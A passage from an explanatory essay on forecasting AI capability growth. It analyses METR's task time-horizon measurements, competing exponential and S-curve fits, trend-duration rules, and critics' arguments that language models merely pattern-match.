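P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for *t* gives

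80% horizon = *h* ÷ 4^(1/β)

With a 12-hour horizon and β = 0.6, which roughly reproduces METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only 1.2 hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, because the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand. A 50% success rate does not mean the system has an even chance on every task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours at the time, always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed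 about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In the example above, requiring 80% makes the horizon ten times shorter, and making up the difference takes 3.3 doublings. But METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard delays when models reach a given task length without necessarily slowing the trend. The length of the delay is uncertain, and nobody has properly measured a 99% horizon.

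A few failures on very easy tasks can shift the fitted curve and change the horizon estimates. In March, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had flattened the curve, which lowered the 80% horizon and raised the 50% horizon.

### One series, several doubling times

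The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction that METR made in March 2026, and its interval comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
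| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The estimate depends on the release date at which the line starts. In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for the original suite of 170 tasks and the current suite of 228.

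| Models included | Original suite | Current suite | Growth per year, current suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR calls 196 days seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top row uses their old scores in both columns.

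The new task suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The March correction then reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, but this barely changes the slope because it removes at most about a third of a doubling.

Other estimates fall between the extremes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before its November update. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which works out at a doubling every three and a half months. He also warned that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

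The choice of doubling time makes a large difference to forecasts. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

| Doubling time | Time to reach a working month | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |
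| 4 months | 14 months | July 2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | March 2028 |

Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the doubling time, which grow with every further doubling. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, mostly because the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. Leaving out the public tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. Fitting other reasonable curves reduces the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. But if the true starting point were 8 hours instead of 16, each date in the table would be only one doubling later, or three to six and a half months.

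A similar trend appears outside METR's suite. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, applied the method to 50 problems from a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. The strongest systems' horizon doubled about every 75 days but reached only 2.5 to 4.3 hours by April 2026, partly because the human times came from the five fastest solvers of each problem. Both suites contain only tasks whose answers a program can check, so their agreement is little evidence that the trend holds for other kinds of work.

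### The reply that every exponential becomes an S-curve

Nothing can grow exponentially forever. Sceptics often point out that growth which looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, also called a sigmoid, which rises steeply and then levels off. The usual formula is

*h*(*d*) = γ ÷ (1 + e^(−δ(*d* − *d*₀)))

where *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date, γ is the ceiling and δ sets the steepness. The date *d*₀ is the inflection point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper.

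The formula shows why a ceiling is hard to detect early. At 10% of its ceiling, the curve is only 10% below the exponential it first resembled, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below. If measurements could be wrong by a factor of two, a forecaster could hardly detect the ceiling before the best models were halfway to it. METR similarly notes that when an S-curve is fitted to early data, tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

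Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data already favoured a sigmoid. They fitted a curve to METR's scores on the original suite for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, by minimising mean squared error. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They offered this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and did not claim it was a rigorous forecast.

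Their paper plots the ceiling without giving a number, but readers can estimate it roughly. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes on the original suite, and Grok 4, released in July, had 109. The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes in early June, and its ceiling is about twice that, or a little over three hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the same suite, well above the ceiling, although its confidence interval included the ceiling. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is 12 hours. Mythos Preview followed at 16 hours or more, nearly five times the ceiling. The scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the current suite, which tends to give recent models longer horizons. If we raise the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose, it becomes about five hours. That is near the bottom of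 the interval for Opus 4.6 and less than half its central estimate.

### Why the fit favoured a ceiling

Ge and colleagues measured error in raw time, while METR measures it in logarithms. The two methods give very different weight to old and new models. Consider a curve that misses GPT-4 by a factor of two and GPT-5.1 Codex Max by 10%:

| Model | Horizon, original suite | Size of the miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logs |
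|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | Factor of 2 | 29 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 173 minutes | 10% | 299 | 0.009 |

The small miss on the new model counts ten times as much as the large miss on the old one if errors are measured in minutes, but only about a fiftieth as much if they are measured in logs. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. Their horizons rose over 2025 from 56 minutes to 94, 109, 138 and 173, which is close to a straight line. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best fit puts the inflection in the middle of those models.

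Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they fitted the sigmoid to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted its exponential to minimise error on a log scale. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues test both curves on the data used to fit them. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The data are also far too imprecise to justify a typical miss of 5 minutes, since METR's interval for Codex Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

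Taking logs is better here because the errors in the data are proportional to task length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. Such an error is a few seconds on a short task and many hours on a long one.

Another problem with a sigmoid is that its growth rate on a logarithmic scale can only fall. METR's doubling times became shorter after 2024, and Epoch AI also found that the logarithm of the horizon had accelerated. None of the eight curves Epoch AI tested was a sigmoid, but a single sigmoid cannot produce this acceleration. This argument depends on the acceleration being real, and Lee thinks the jump in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

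### Several S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which progress comes from two technologies:

*h* = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from pre-training and ordinary post-training, and "reasoning" is what training on chains of thought adds. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, and reasoning is zero for models without that training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fit, base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattened.

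Both curves were too low well before July. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from Codex Max's 173 minutes, it would have been under four hours in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Even allowing for the change of suite, progress was faster than either side of the dispute projected.

A theorem in the paper shows how a series of S-curves can look like one exponential. It concerns the product of *k* sigmoids, one for each technology, whose inflection points are evenly spaced, at least two time units apart. Before the first inflection, every sigmoid grows like e^*x*, where *x* is time, so the product grows like e^(*kx*). Each time a sigmoid levels off, the coefficient of *x* falls by about one. With three technologies, growth slows from roughly e^(3*x*) to e^(2*x*), then to e^*x*, and then stops. After the last inflection, the product stays between a quarter of its maximum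 and its maximum.

The plateau follows from assuming a fixed number of technologies. If researchers keep adding new ones, growth can continue indefinitely even though each technology levels off. The theorem's product also slows at every step, so it can't describe the faster growth since 2024. The fitted model can, because it includes reasoning as a new source of growth. Ge and colleagues conclude that the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that curve fitting can't settle this. They are right about that, and anyone who extends the exponential faces the same problem.

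### A rule for trends that nobody understands

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that all exponentials end but denies that this tells us when. He proposes a default for a trend we don't understand: expect it to last about as long again as it already has. For a trend that has lasted *t* years,

P(ends within *s* more years) = *s* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

The formula follows from assuming that we see the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend has lasted *t* years so far and will last *T* years in total, the fraction already over, *t* ÷ *T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next *s* years if *T* is less than *t* + *s*, which means that *t* ÷ *T* is greater than *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). The probability of that is 1 − *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*), which equals *s* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

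Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two more years is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%, rising to 42% within five years and 50% within seven.

He writes that a process will "on average" continue for as long as it already has, but that figure is the median. Half of all such trends last at least as long again. The mean is infinite, because the chance that a trend already *t* years old will last another *s* years, *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*), falls so slowly as *s* grows that a few extremely long-lived trends dominate the average.

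The result depends heavily on the start date. Alexander describes the rule as predicting when a trend will next change shape, based on the time since its last change. METR's trend seems to have sped up in 2024. By December 2026 the faster trend was only about three years old, so the rule gives it a 40% chance (2 ÷ 5) of ending within two years. The slower trend since 2019 would take 22 months to go from 16 hours to a working month, and the rule gives it a 79% chance of lasting that long. The faster trend, with its 89-day doubling time, would take only 10 months, but it is younger, so its chance of lasting long enough is about the same, at 78%.

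A trend can also end by speeding up. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A forecaster who uses the rule should not count every change in a trend as evidence for scepticism.

The rule fails when we already know how long similar things last. For example, it gives an 80-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 160. It also fails when we don't observe the trend at a random moment. People tend to study a trend after it has become impressive, and some start asking how long it will last because they have seen signs of trouble. For AI, we know a lot about the inputs, including that spending cannot keep growing at its present rate into the 2030s. The rule is most useful for the part we don't understand, such as how often researchers will find something as productive as reasoning.

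Alexander argues more broadly that someone who predicts AI will level off below a particular point should either explain which limit will stop it or accept a default like this one. That seems fair, but a forecaster who is certain that the trend will last another five years also needs a reason to ignore the 42%.

### Known limits and the record of past technologies

Forecasters who understand a trend's limit can do better than the rule. Alexander gives the example of airspeed records. Propeller aircraft improved until they approached their limits, then jet engines replaced them and improved in turn. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. An engineer could have estimated the top speed of each type of engine, and an economist could have predicted that no government would pay for the next one. Ge and colleagues have this pattern in mind, and the series ended when no one paid for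 a new technology.

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake of expecting a trend to end too early. In its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast that solar panel installations would level off, but they kept growing. Alexander also cites repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, but the rates kept falling. He picked these cases because people had predicted an end too early. It would be just as easy to collect trends that people extended too far, so his examples can't show how often each mistake occurs.

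Moore's law is the usual example of an exponential that lasted. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that the density of components on a chip kept doubling for more than 50 years. The rate was less steady than that suggests, as Gordon Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two in 1975. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues also calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A trend can therefore outlast many predictions of its end and still slow down, and it may continue only while its inputs keep growing.

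Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested this kind of extrapolation more systematically in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They collected cost histories for 53 technologies, made forecasts using only the data available at each past date, and compared them with what happened next. They treated progress as a random walk with drift, which means that the logarithm of cost falls at a steady average rate with random variation each year. In the simplest version of the model, the standard deviation of the forecast error is

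σ × √(τ + τ² ÷ *m*)

where σ is the typical yearly variation, τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of past data. The first term under the root comes from future surprises. The second comes from having estimated the average rate from limited data, and it dominates once τ exceeds *m*.

If, for illustration, the growth of AI horizons varied by one doubling a year around its average, a forecast two years ahead based on seven years of data would have a standard deviation of 1.6 doublings, or a factor of 3 in each direction. Seven years ahead, it would be 3.7 doublings, or a factor of 13. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which may behave more regularly than capabilities, and they could not include technologies that failed too early to leave a long enough record. Their work still supports extrapolating a steady trend for less time than it has already lasted, with an uncertainty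 interval that widens each year.

A forecaster can combine these approaches for METR's horizon. Orders for chips and data centres make the growth of compute fairly predictable through 2027. After that, if effective compute grows ninefold a year instead of 15-fold, and each doubling of the horizon still needs the same multiple of effective compute, the doubling time lengthens from four months to about five. A gradual slowdown seems more likely than a sudden halt. The duration rule then suggests a further 20% to 40% chance that the trend breaks within two years for unforeseen reasons.

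### Where the measurements run out

METR's model assumes that every doubling in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount, but this may not hold at every task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without that assumption, using a flexible curve called a spline to relate difficulty for AI to task length. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, but follows METR's straight line fairly closely elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The spline curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than a METR-style baseline on all 12 scores they calculated.

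GPT-4's horizon, 3.5 minutes, lies inside the flat stretch, and later models crossed it in 2023 and 2024, so a trend line that begins with GPT-4 probably overstates progress in those years. More recent growth doesn't have this problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 1 hour to 12 in just under a year, doubling about every 100 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is about 150 days, still shorter than 196 days. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into hours, and rescaled the result, it was almost identical to METR's chart.

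They are more doubtful about extending the chart to tasks longer than 30 hours, because the relationship may not stay close to a straight line. If it flattens again, the horizon could jump from a week to a month with little improvement in the models, whereas if it steepens, the horizon could stall while models keep improving.

METR's own warning applies even earlier, at 16 hours. Since May 2026 its chart has carried a notice that measurements above that length are unreliable with the current suite. METR estimates a model's horizon by comparing the tasks the model can do with those it can't, and the best models now fail too few tasks for this to work well. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the suite. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take. All 3.4 doublings between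 16 hours and a working month therefore lie beyond the range that METR considers reliable.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addressed part of this problem. According to Newsroom America, it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Results were worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

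Naam finds a similar difference in company data. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. Four months is short, and the mix of tasks that employees give to AI may have changed. Even so, a forecaster whose target includes choosing research directions or managing projects has hardly any data to extrapolate from yet.

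## Turning the pattern-matching objection into testable claims

Curve fitting cannot reveal a ceiling until the best systems are close to it. Supporters of the pattern-matching objection think they can predict one earlier by reasoning about how the systems learn. But they mean different things by the objection, and some are not making a forecast.

### What the critics argue

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, put the objection most precisely. They call any observable piece of language "form", whether it consists of marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation

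M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out the speaker's intent, which concerns an actual window. A system that learns only from text sees E but never I. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn M, however much text it gets.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies with praise that B used in similar-looking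 exchanges, and A accepts it because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

The bear example turns the argument into a forecast. In John Searle's older Chinese room argument, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so no performance could refute him. Bender and Koller instead predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also takes them to mean that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. As an example, Bender and Koller showed that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that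 no pure language model could. OpenAI's GPT-3 was adding two-digit numbers within the year.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a different argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about harms, such as biased text and research effort spent on the wrong problems. They allow that a large model might manipulate form well enough to "cheat its way through tests" of understanding, and ask what anyone would learn from that. They are warning about how to interpret high scores, and they set no limit on how high scores can go.

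Gary Marcus does predict a limit. Since the 1990s he has argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on cases outside that range. In one demonstration he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it answered 1110. The training examples fitted both "copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0". The network's answer followed the second rule, although people infer the first. Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit symbols and variables as well as neural networks.

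François Chollet, a former Google researcher, distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring them. Leaving out his weightings, for a given level of skill,

intelligence ≈ average of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]

taken over a range of tasks. If one system learns a game in ten hours and another needs ten thousand hours to play equally well, they have the same skill but very different intelligence. A developer can therefore buy almost any level of skill with enough training data. Chollet's argument sets no ceiling on familiar tasks, but he expects models that only get bigger to keep failing on tasks that nobody could have prepared them for.

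Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a world model, a component that predicts how the world would change if the system took a given action. A system with one can compare plans before acting. LeCun also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then

P(answer of *n* tokens is still right) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

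With *e* at 0.1%, the chance is 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. This is a clear forecast about performance, but it assumes that models never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice an error and start again, so the formula does not describe them. The argument about world models doesn't depend on the formula.

### Four claims in one objection

These critics make at least four separate claims. They rarely give dates, so the table lists each claim in a form a forecaster could check.

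| Claim | What it predicts | By when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No understanding: the systems do not grasp meaning | Nothing about performance | No date | No test result |
| No generalisation: they fail on problems unlike their training data | When a problem becomes less familiar but no harder, their success falls much further than people's | Now, in every current model | Their success falls no further than people's |
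| No later learning: they cannot learn from experience after training | After months in a job, they are little better at it than on the first day | Now, and for as long as the method stays the same | A system that improves at a job over months about as much as a new employee |
| No remedy in scale: growth will not mend these faults | The faults persist in much larger models | When a stated amount of compute has been spent | The faults shrink steadily as models grow |

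A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, grants that language models get real understanding from pre-training, but argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that they cannot go on learning as people do.

### Understanding needs a link to performance

The claim that AI systems lack understanding yields a forecast only when combined with the premise that some task X requires understanding. If a system then does X, either the claim or the premise is false, but the result doesn't show which. A sceptic can therefore always keep the claim by deciding that X never required understanding. Bender and Koller admit that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if a system translated accurately after training on separate texts in two languages, with no examples of translations. The alternative, they say,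 would be that accurate translation does not require understanding.

That may well be true of translation, but someone who says the same after every success is not forecasting anything. Sceptics can avoid this by naming X in advance. "No system without understanding will run a small company at a profit for a year" is a forecast, and so is the same claim about writing a publishable mathematics paper. Bender and Koller's "sufficiently sensitive test" is too vague, because once a system passes a test, anyone can say the test was not sensitive enough. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) makes the related complaint that the octopus test, when used as an actual test, has the same severe drawbacks as the Turing test.

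Philosophers cannot settle whether a system understands from test scores either, because the answer depends on how they define "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) applies Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference, the thing a word picks out, and sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A system that has seen only text lacks meaning if meaning is reference, but arguably has some if meaning includes sense. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) similarly argues that Bender and Koller's proof is convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. It adds that researchers have wrongly cited the proof as evidence of a specific defect in recent models that a better training technique could fix.

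Others reject the idea that text is too little to learn from. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that a language model could in principle master language as a person does. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the word representations of text-only models onto those of image models precisely enough to retrieve the right visual concept. This suggests that text preserves a good deal of information about how things in the world relate, and that the octopus could have used this information.

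The strict argument no longer applies to the systems that people make forecasts about. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. They accept that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. They also accept that unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, give a learner partial access to what code means. Developers now train frontier models on images and reward them for code that passes tests. These models may still lack understanding, but showing that would take a new argument.

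### Problems unlike the training data

A child can get a decent score in arithmetic by memorising that anything times 0 is 0 and that a single digit times 11 is that digit written twice. A teacher can check for this by asking for 23 × 47. Tests of generalisation likewise change whatever a memoriser could rely on and keep the reasoning as hard as before. Bender and Koller cite an early case in which the language model BERT did surprisingly well at judging arguments, but its accuracy fell to chance when researchers added negated versions so that particular words no longer hinted at the right answer.

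People also do worse on unfamiliar problems, so a fall in the model's score proves little by itself. A better measure is

excess drop = (model's fall in success) − (people's fall in success)

Suppose a model scores 90% on familiar problems and 60% on unfamiliar ones, while people score 90% and 80%. The model's score drops by 30 percentage points and people's by 10, so the model's excess drop is 20 points. Marcus's view implies that this excess will stay large in bigger models. If it fell from 20 points to 12 to 5 over successive generations, that would be strong evidence against his view.

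Testers must decide which problems count as unfamiliar to the model before they see the results. Otherwise a sceptic can attribute any success to similar examples in the training data, and an optimist can dismiss any failure by calling the problem unfair. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the best tests use problems written after training ended or puzzles with newly invented rules.

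A forecaster also has to estimate how much of the target work is unfamiliar in this sense. Byrnes points out that models train on so much text that they can do a great deal without needing a concept from outside it. Most software engineering combines known techniques, so an Automated Coder might be possible even if Marcus is right. That weakness would matter much more for an AGI that had to do every mainly non-physical job, and most of all for original science.

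### Learning after training

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. The model can use the text in its context, but each new conversation starts from the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* defines continual learning as a model updating its behaviour as it receives new observations, without retraining from scratch and usually with the aim of retaining what it has already learned.

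Byrnes proposes an unusually clear test. A language model would be trained on data with all linear algebra removed, along with everything that builds on it. It would then be given linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, though nobody has run the experiment.

His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't know what multiplying by a matrix does. As a student reads over several weeks, her brain changes, and sentences she couldn't follow in the first week are easy by the fourth. A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. On every pass it has to process the textbooks again with the same weights, and its own notes are just more text to process. Byrnes thinks no amount of notes will help if understanding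 eigenvectors takes more successive steps than the model has layers.

One commenter replied that notes can carry understanding from one pass to the next. A model that has worked out what a matrix does could write an explanation tailored to itself. Its early layers could then process that explanation quickly, leaving the later layers free for the next concept. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing such notes. He agreed that current models are bad at this. He also doubted that automating AI research requires learning anything as new as linear algebra was in the 19th century, since models already learn the relevant mathematics in training.

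Developers could also let the weights change. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small adjustment to the model's weights. Byrnes does not count this as "real" continual learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods like this may be closer to working than most people assume. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that most of the field instead treats the problem as one of managing what goes into the context.

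A forecaster can avoid a dispute over definitions by measuring how much a system improves on the job. The forecaster could have the system do one job for three months, then compare it with a fresh copy and with an employee who started the same job at the same time. If the system has improved as much as the employee, it doesn't matter whether the improvement is stored in weights or in notes.

Even sceptics who stress this weakness may expect AGI fairly soon. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models lack the capabilities needed for broad economic value, and that blaming slow adoption instead is "cope". He still expected AGI within "the next decade or two".

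### How much scaling is "no amount"?

The claim that no amount of scaling will help is a ceiling claim, a prediction that a kind of system will stay below a stated level of performance however large it gets. Taken literally, it would be refuted if a system reached that level, but it could never be confirmed by any date. It is also probably false, but for a reason that is of no use to anyone. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, explains why in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, which collects arguments for a view he says is not necessarily his own.

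Skalse imagines a program that stores all its training data in a lookup table and predicts whichever word most often followed the same text before. With enough data, it would eventually predict text as well as anything could. But if each token has only ten plausible successors, there are 10²⁰ plausible passages of just 20 tokens, over 300,000 times the number of tokens in the estimated stock of human text. Defenders of scaling therefore need to show that a method would work with an amount of data and compute that somebody could actually supply. A sceptic can dispute that without claiming the method would never work.

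A training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP may be feasible by 2030, so a sceptic could predict, for example, that no language model trained with up to that much compute will meet every criterion on half the tasks in AA-Briefcase by the end of 2030. This prediction could be proved wrong, but the sceptic also has to say which systems count. If a language model passes only because it can run a separate planning program, Marcus could fairly say that he was right about the need for symbols, but anyone who had expected advanced AI to arrive late because of his argument would still have been wrong.

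### From the training objective to the method

Training these systems to predict text does not necessarily limit them to shallow prediction, though many people defend the objection by arguing that it does. Training never checks how a model arrived at its output, so any internal process that improves predictions can persist.

A model that has to predict what follows "4,817 + 2,968 =" could memorise the common sums and guess the rest, or it could learn to add. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and few of the sums appear in any text. Both methods reduce the model's error, but addition reduces it further because it works for every pair, and it takes less storage. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small network can begin by memorising sums and later switch to a general method. Similarly, text is full of proofs, diagnoses and legal arguments, and a model that could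 follow the reasoning would predict the next line better than one that could not.

Natural selection is a common analogy. It favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, yet it produced people who do mathematics. It also produced millions of species without that ability, so the analogy shows that a narrow objective can lead to broad abilities, but not that it usually does.

The premise is out of date too, because developers also train models with reinforcement learning. A sceptic can reply that this training rewards correctness only where a program can check the answer, but that objection is narrower than the original.

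Skalse's collection contains better arguments for a limit. One is that GPT-1, from 2018, was already better than people at predicting the next word but far worse at answering questions. So a model can reach human level at its training task without reaching it at other tasks. People who extrapolate from falling prediction error have to argue either that much better prediction would be enough for general intelligence, or that training builds its components along the way. Both are possible, but falling error alone doesn't establish either.

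Chess programs beat the best players by searching through enormous numbers of moves, although many people had believed they would need to form abstract plans such as "control the centre". There may likewise be many ways to predict text well, including a vast collection of simple rules of thumb that would break down in new situations. This is the best reply to the point about proofs and diagnoses, because a sceptic can accept that reasoning would help prediction and still deny that training had to produce it.

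Skalse also describes a "fallacy of the successful first step". Decision trees, a simple machine-learning method, can correctly classify 45% of the images in a standard test, but no decision tree will reach 99%. The search method that mastered chess could not master Go. Each new level of performance seems to rule out most of the methods that reached the previous one. He compares scaling to building a ladder to the moon, where every extra metre brings the climber a metre closer. The comparison is fair as a warning, but engineers can calculate where a ladder will buckle, and nobody can do the same for language models. Language models have also passed many levels at which critics expected them to stop, which should count as some evidence that they can improve further.

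The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the most ambitious argument. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one, and people can think thoughts that nobody has had before, such as that Alexander the Great never visited a McDonald's. Fodor concluded that thought must have parts that combine by rules, as language does. On this argument, neural networks should hit a limit because they do not naturally form such structures. But brains also consist of neurons with continuously varying signals, and they do form these structures. Brains develop differently from artificial networks, as a sceptic can point out, so we need experiments to find out whether training can produce the same structures.

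### Reading intelligence off a rising score

Optimists make the opposite mistake when they infer a general ability from a score. People who do well on one hard exam tend to do well on others and in demanding jobs, so their scores can indicate abilities that the exam doesn't test. Chollet's distinction explains why the same correlations may not hold in machines. A developer can raise a model's score by giving it more practice, without making it any faster at learning anything else.

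A forecaster can extrapolate a trend correctly and still misjudge what it means, as happened with computer chess. The ratings of the best programs rose fairly steadily for decades, and someone who extrapolated them in the 1980s could have predicted roughly when a computer would beat the world champion. But they would have been badly mistaken to expect that computer to be generally intelligent.

Fluent language makes it easier to overestimate a system's abilities. Skalse notes that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, struck many users as intelligent, probably because only intelligent beings had talked to them before. A rising test score is good evidence about future scores on the same test and fair evidence about similar tasks. Judging whether models can do a whole occupation requires separate evidence from that occupation, and so far that evidence shows them performing much less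 well.

### If today's methods do have a limit

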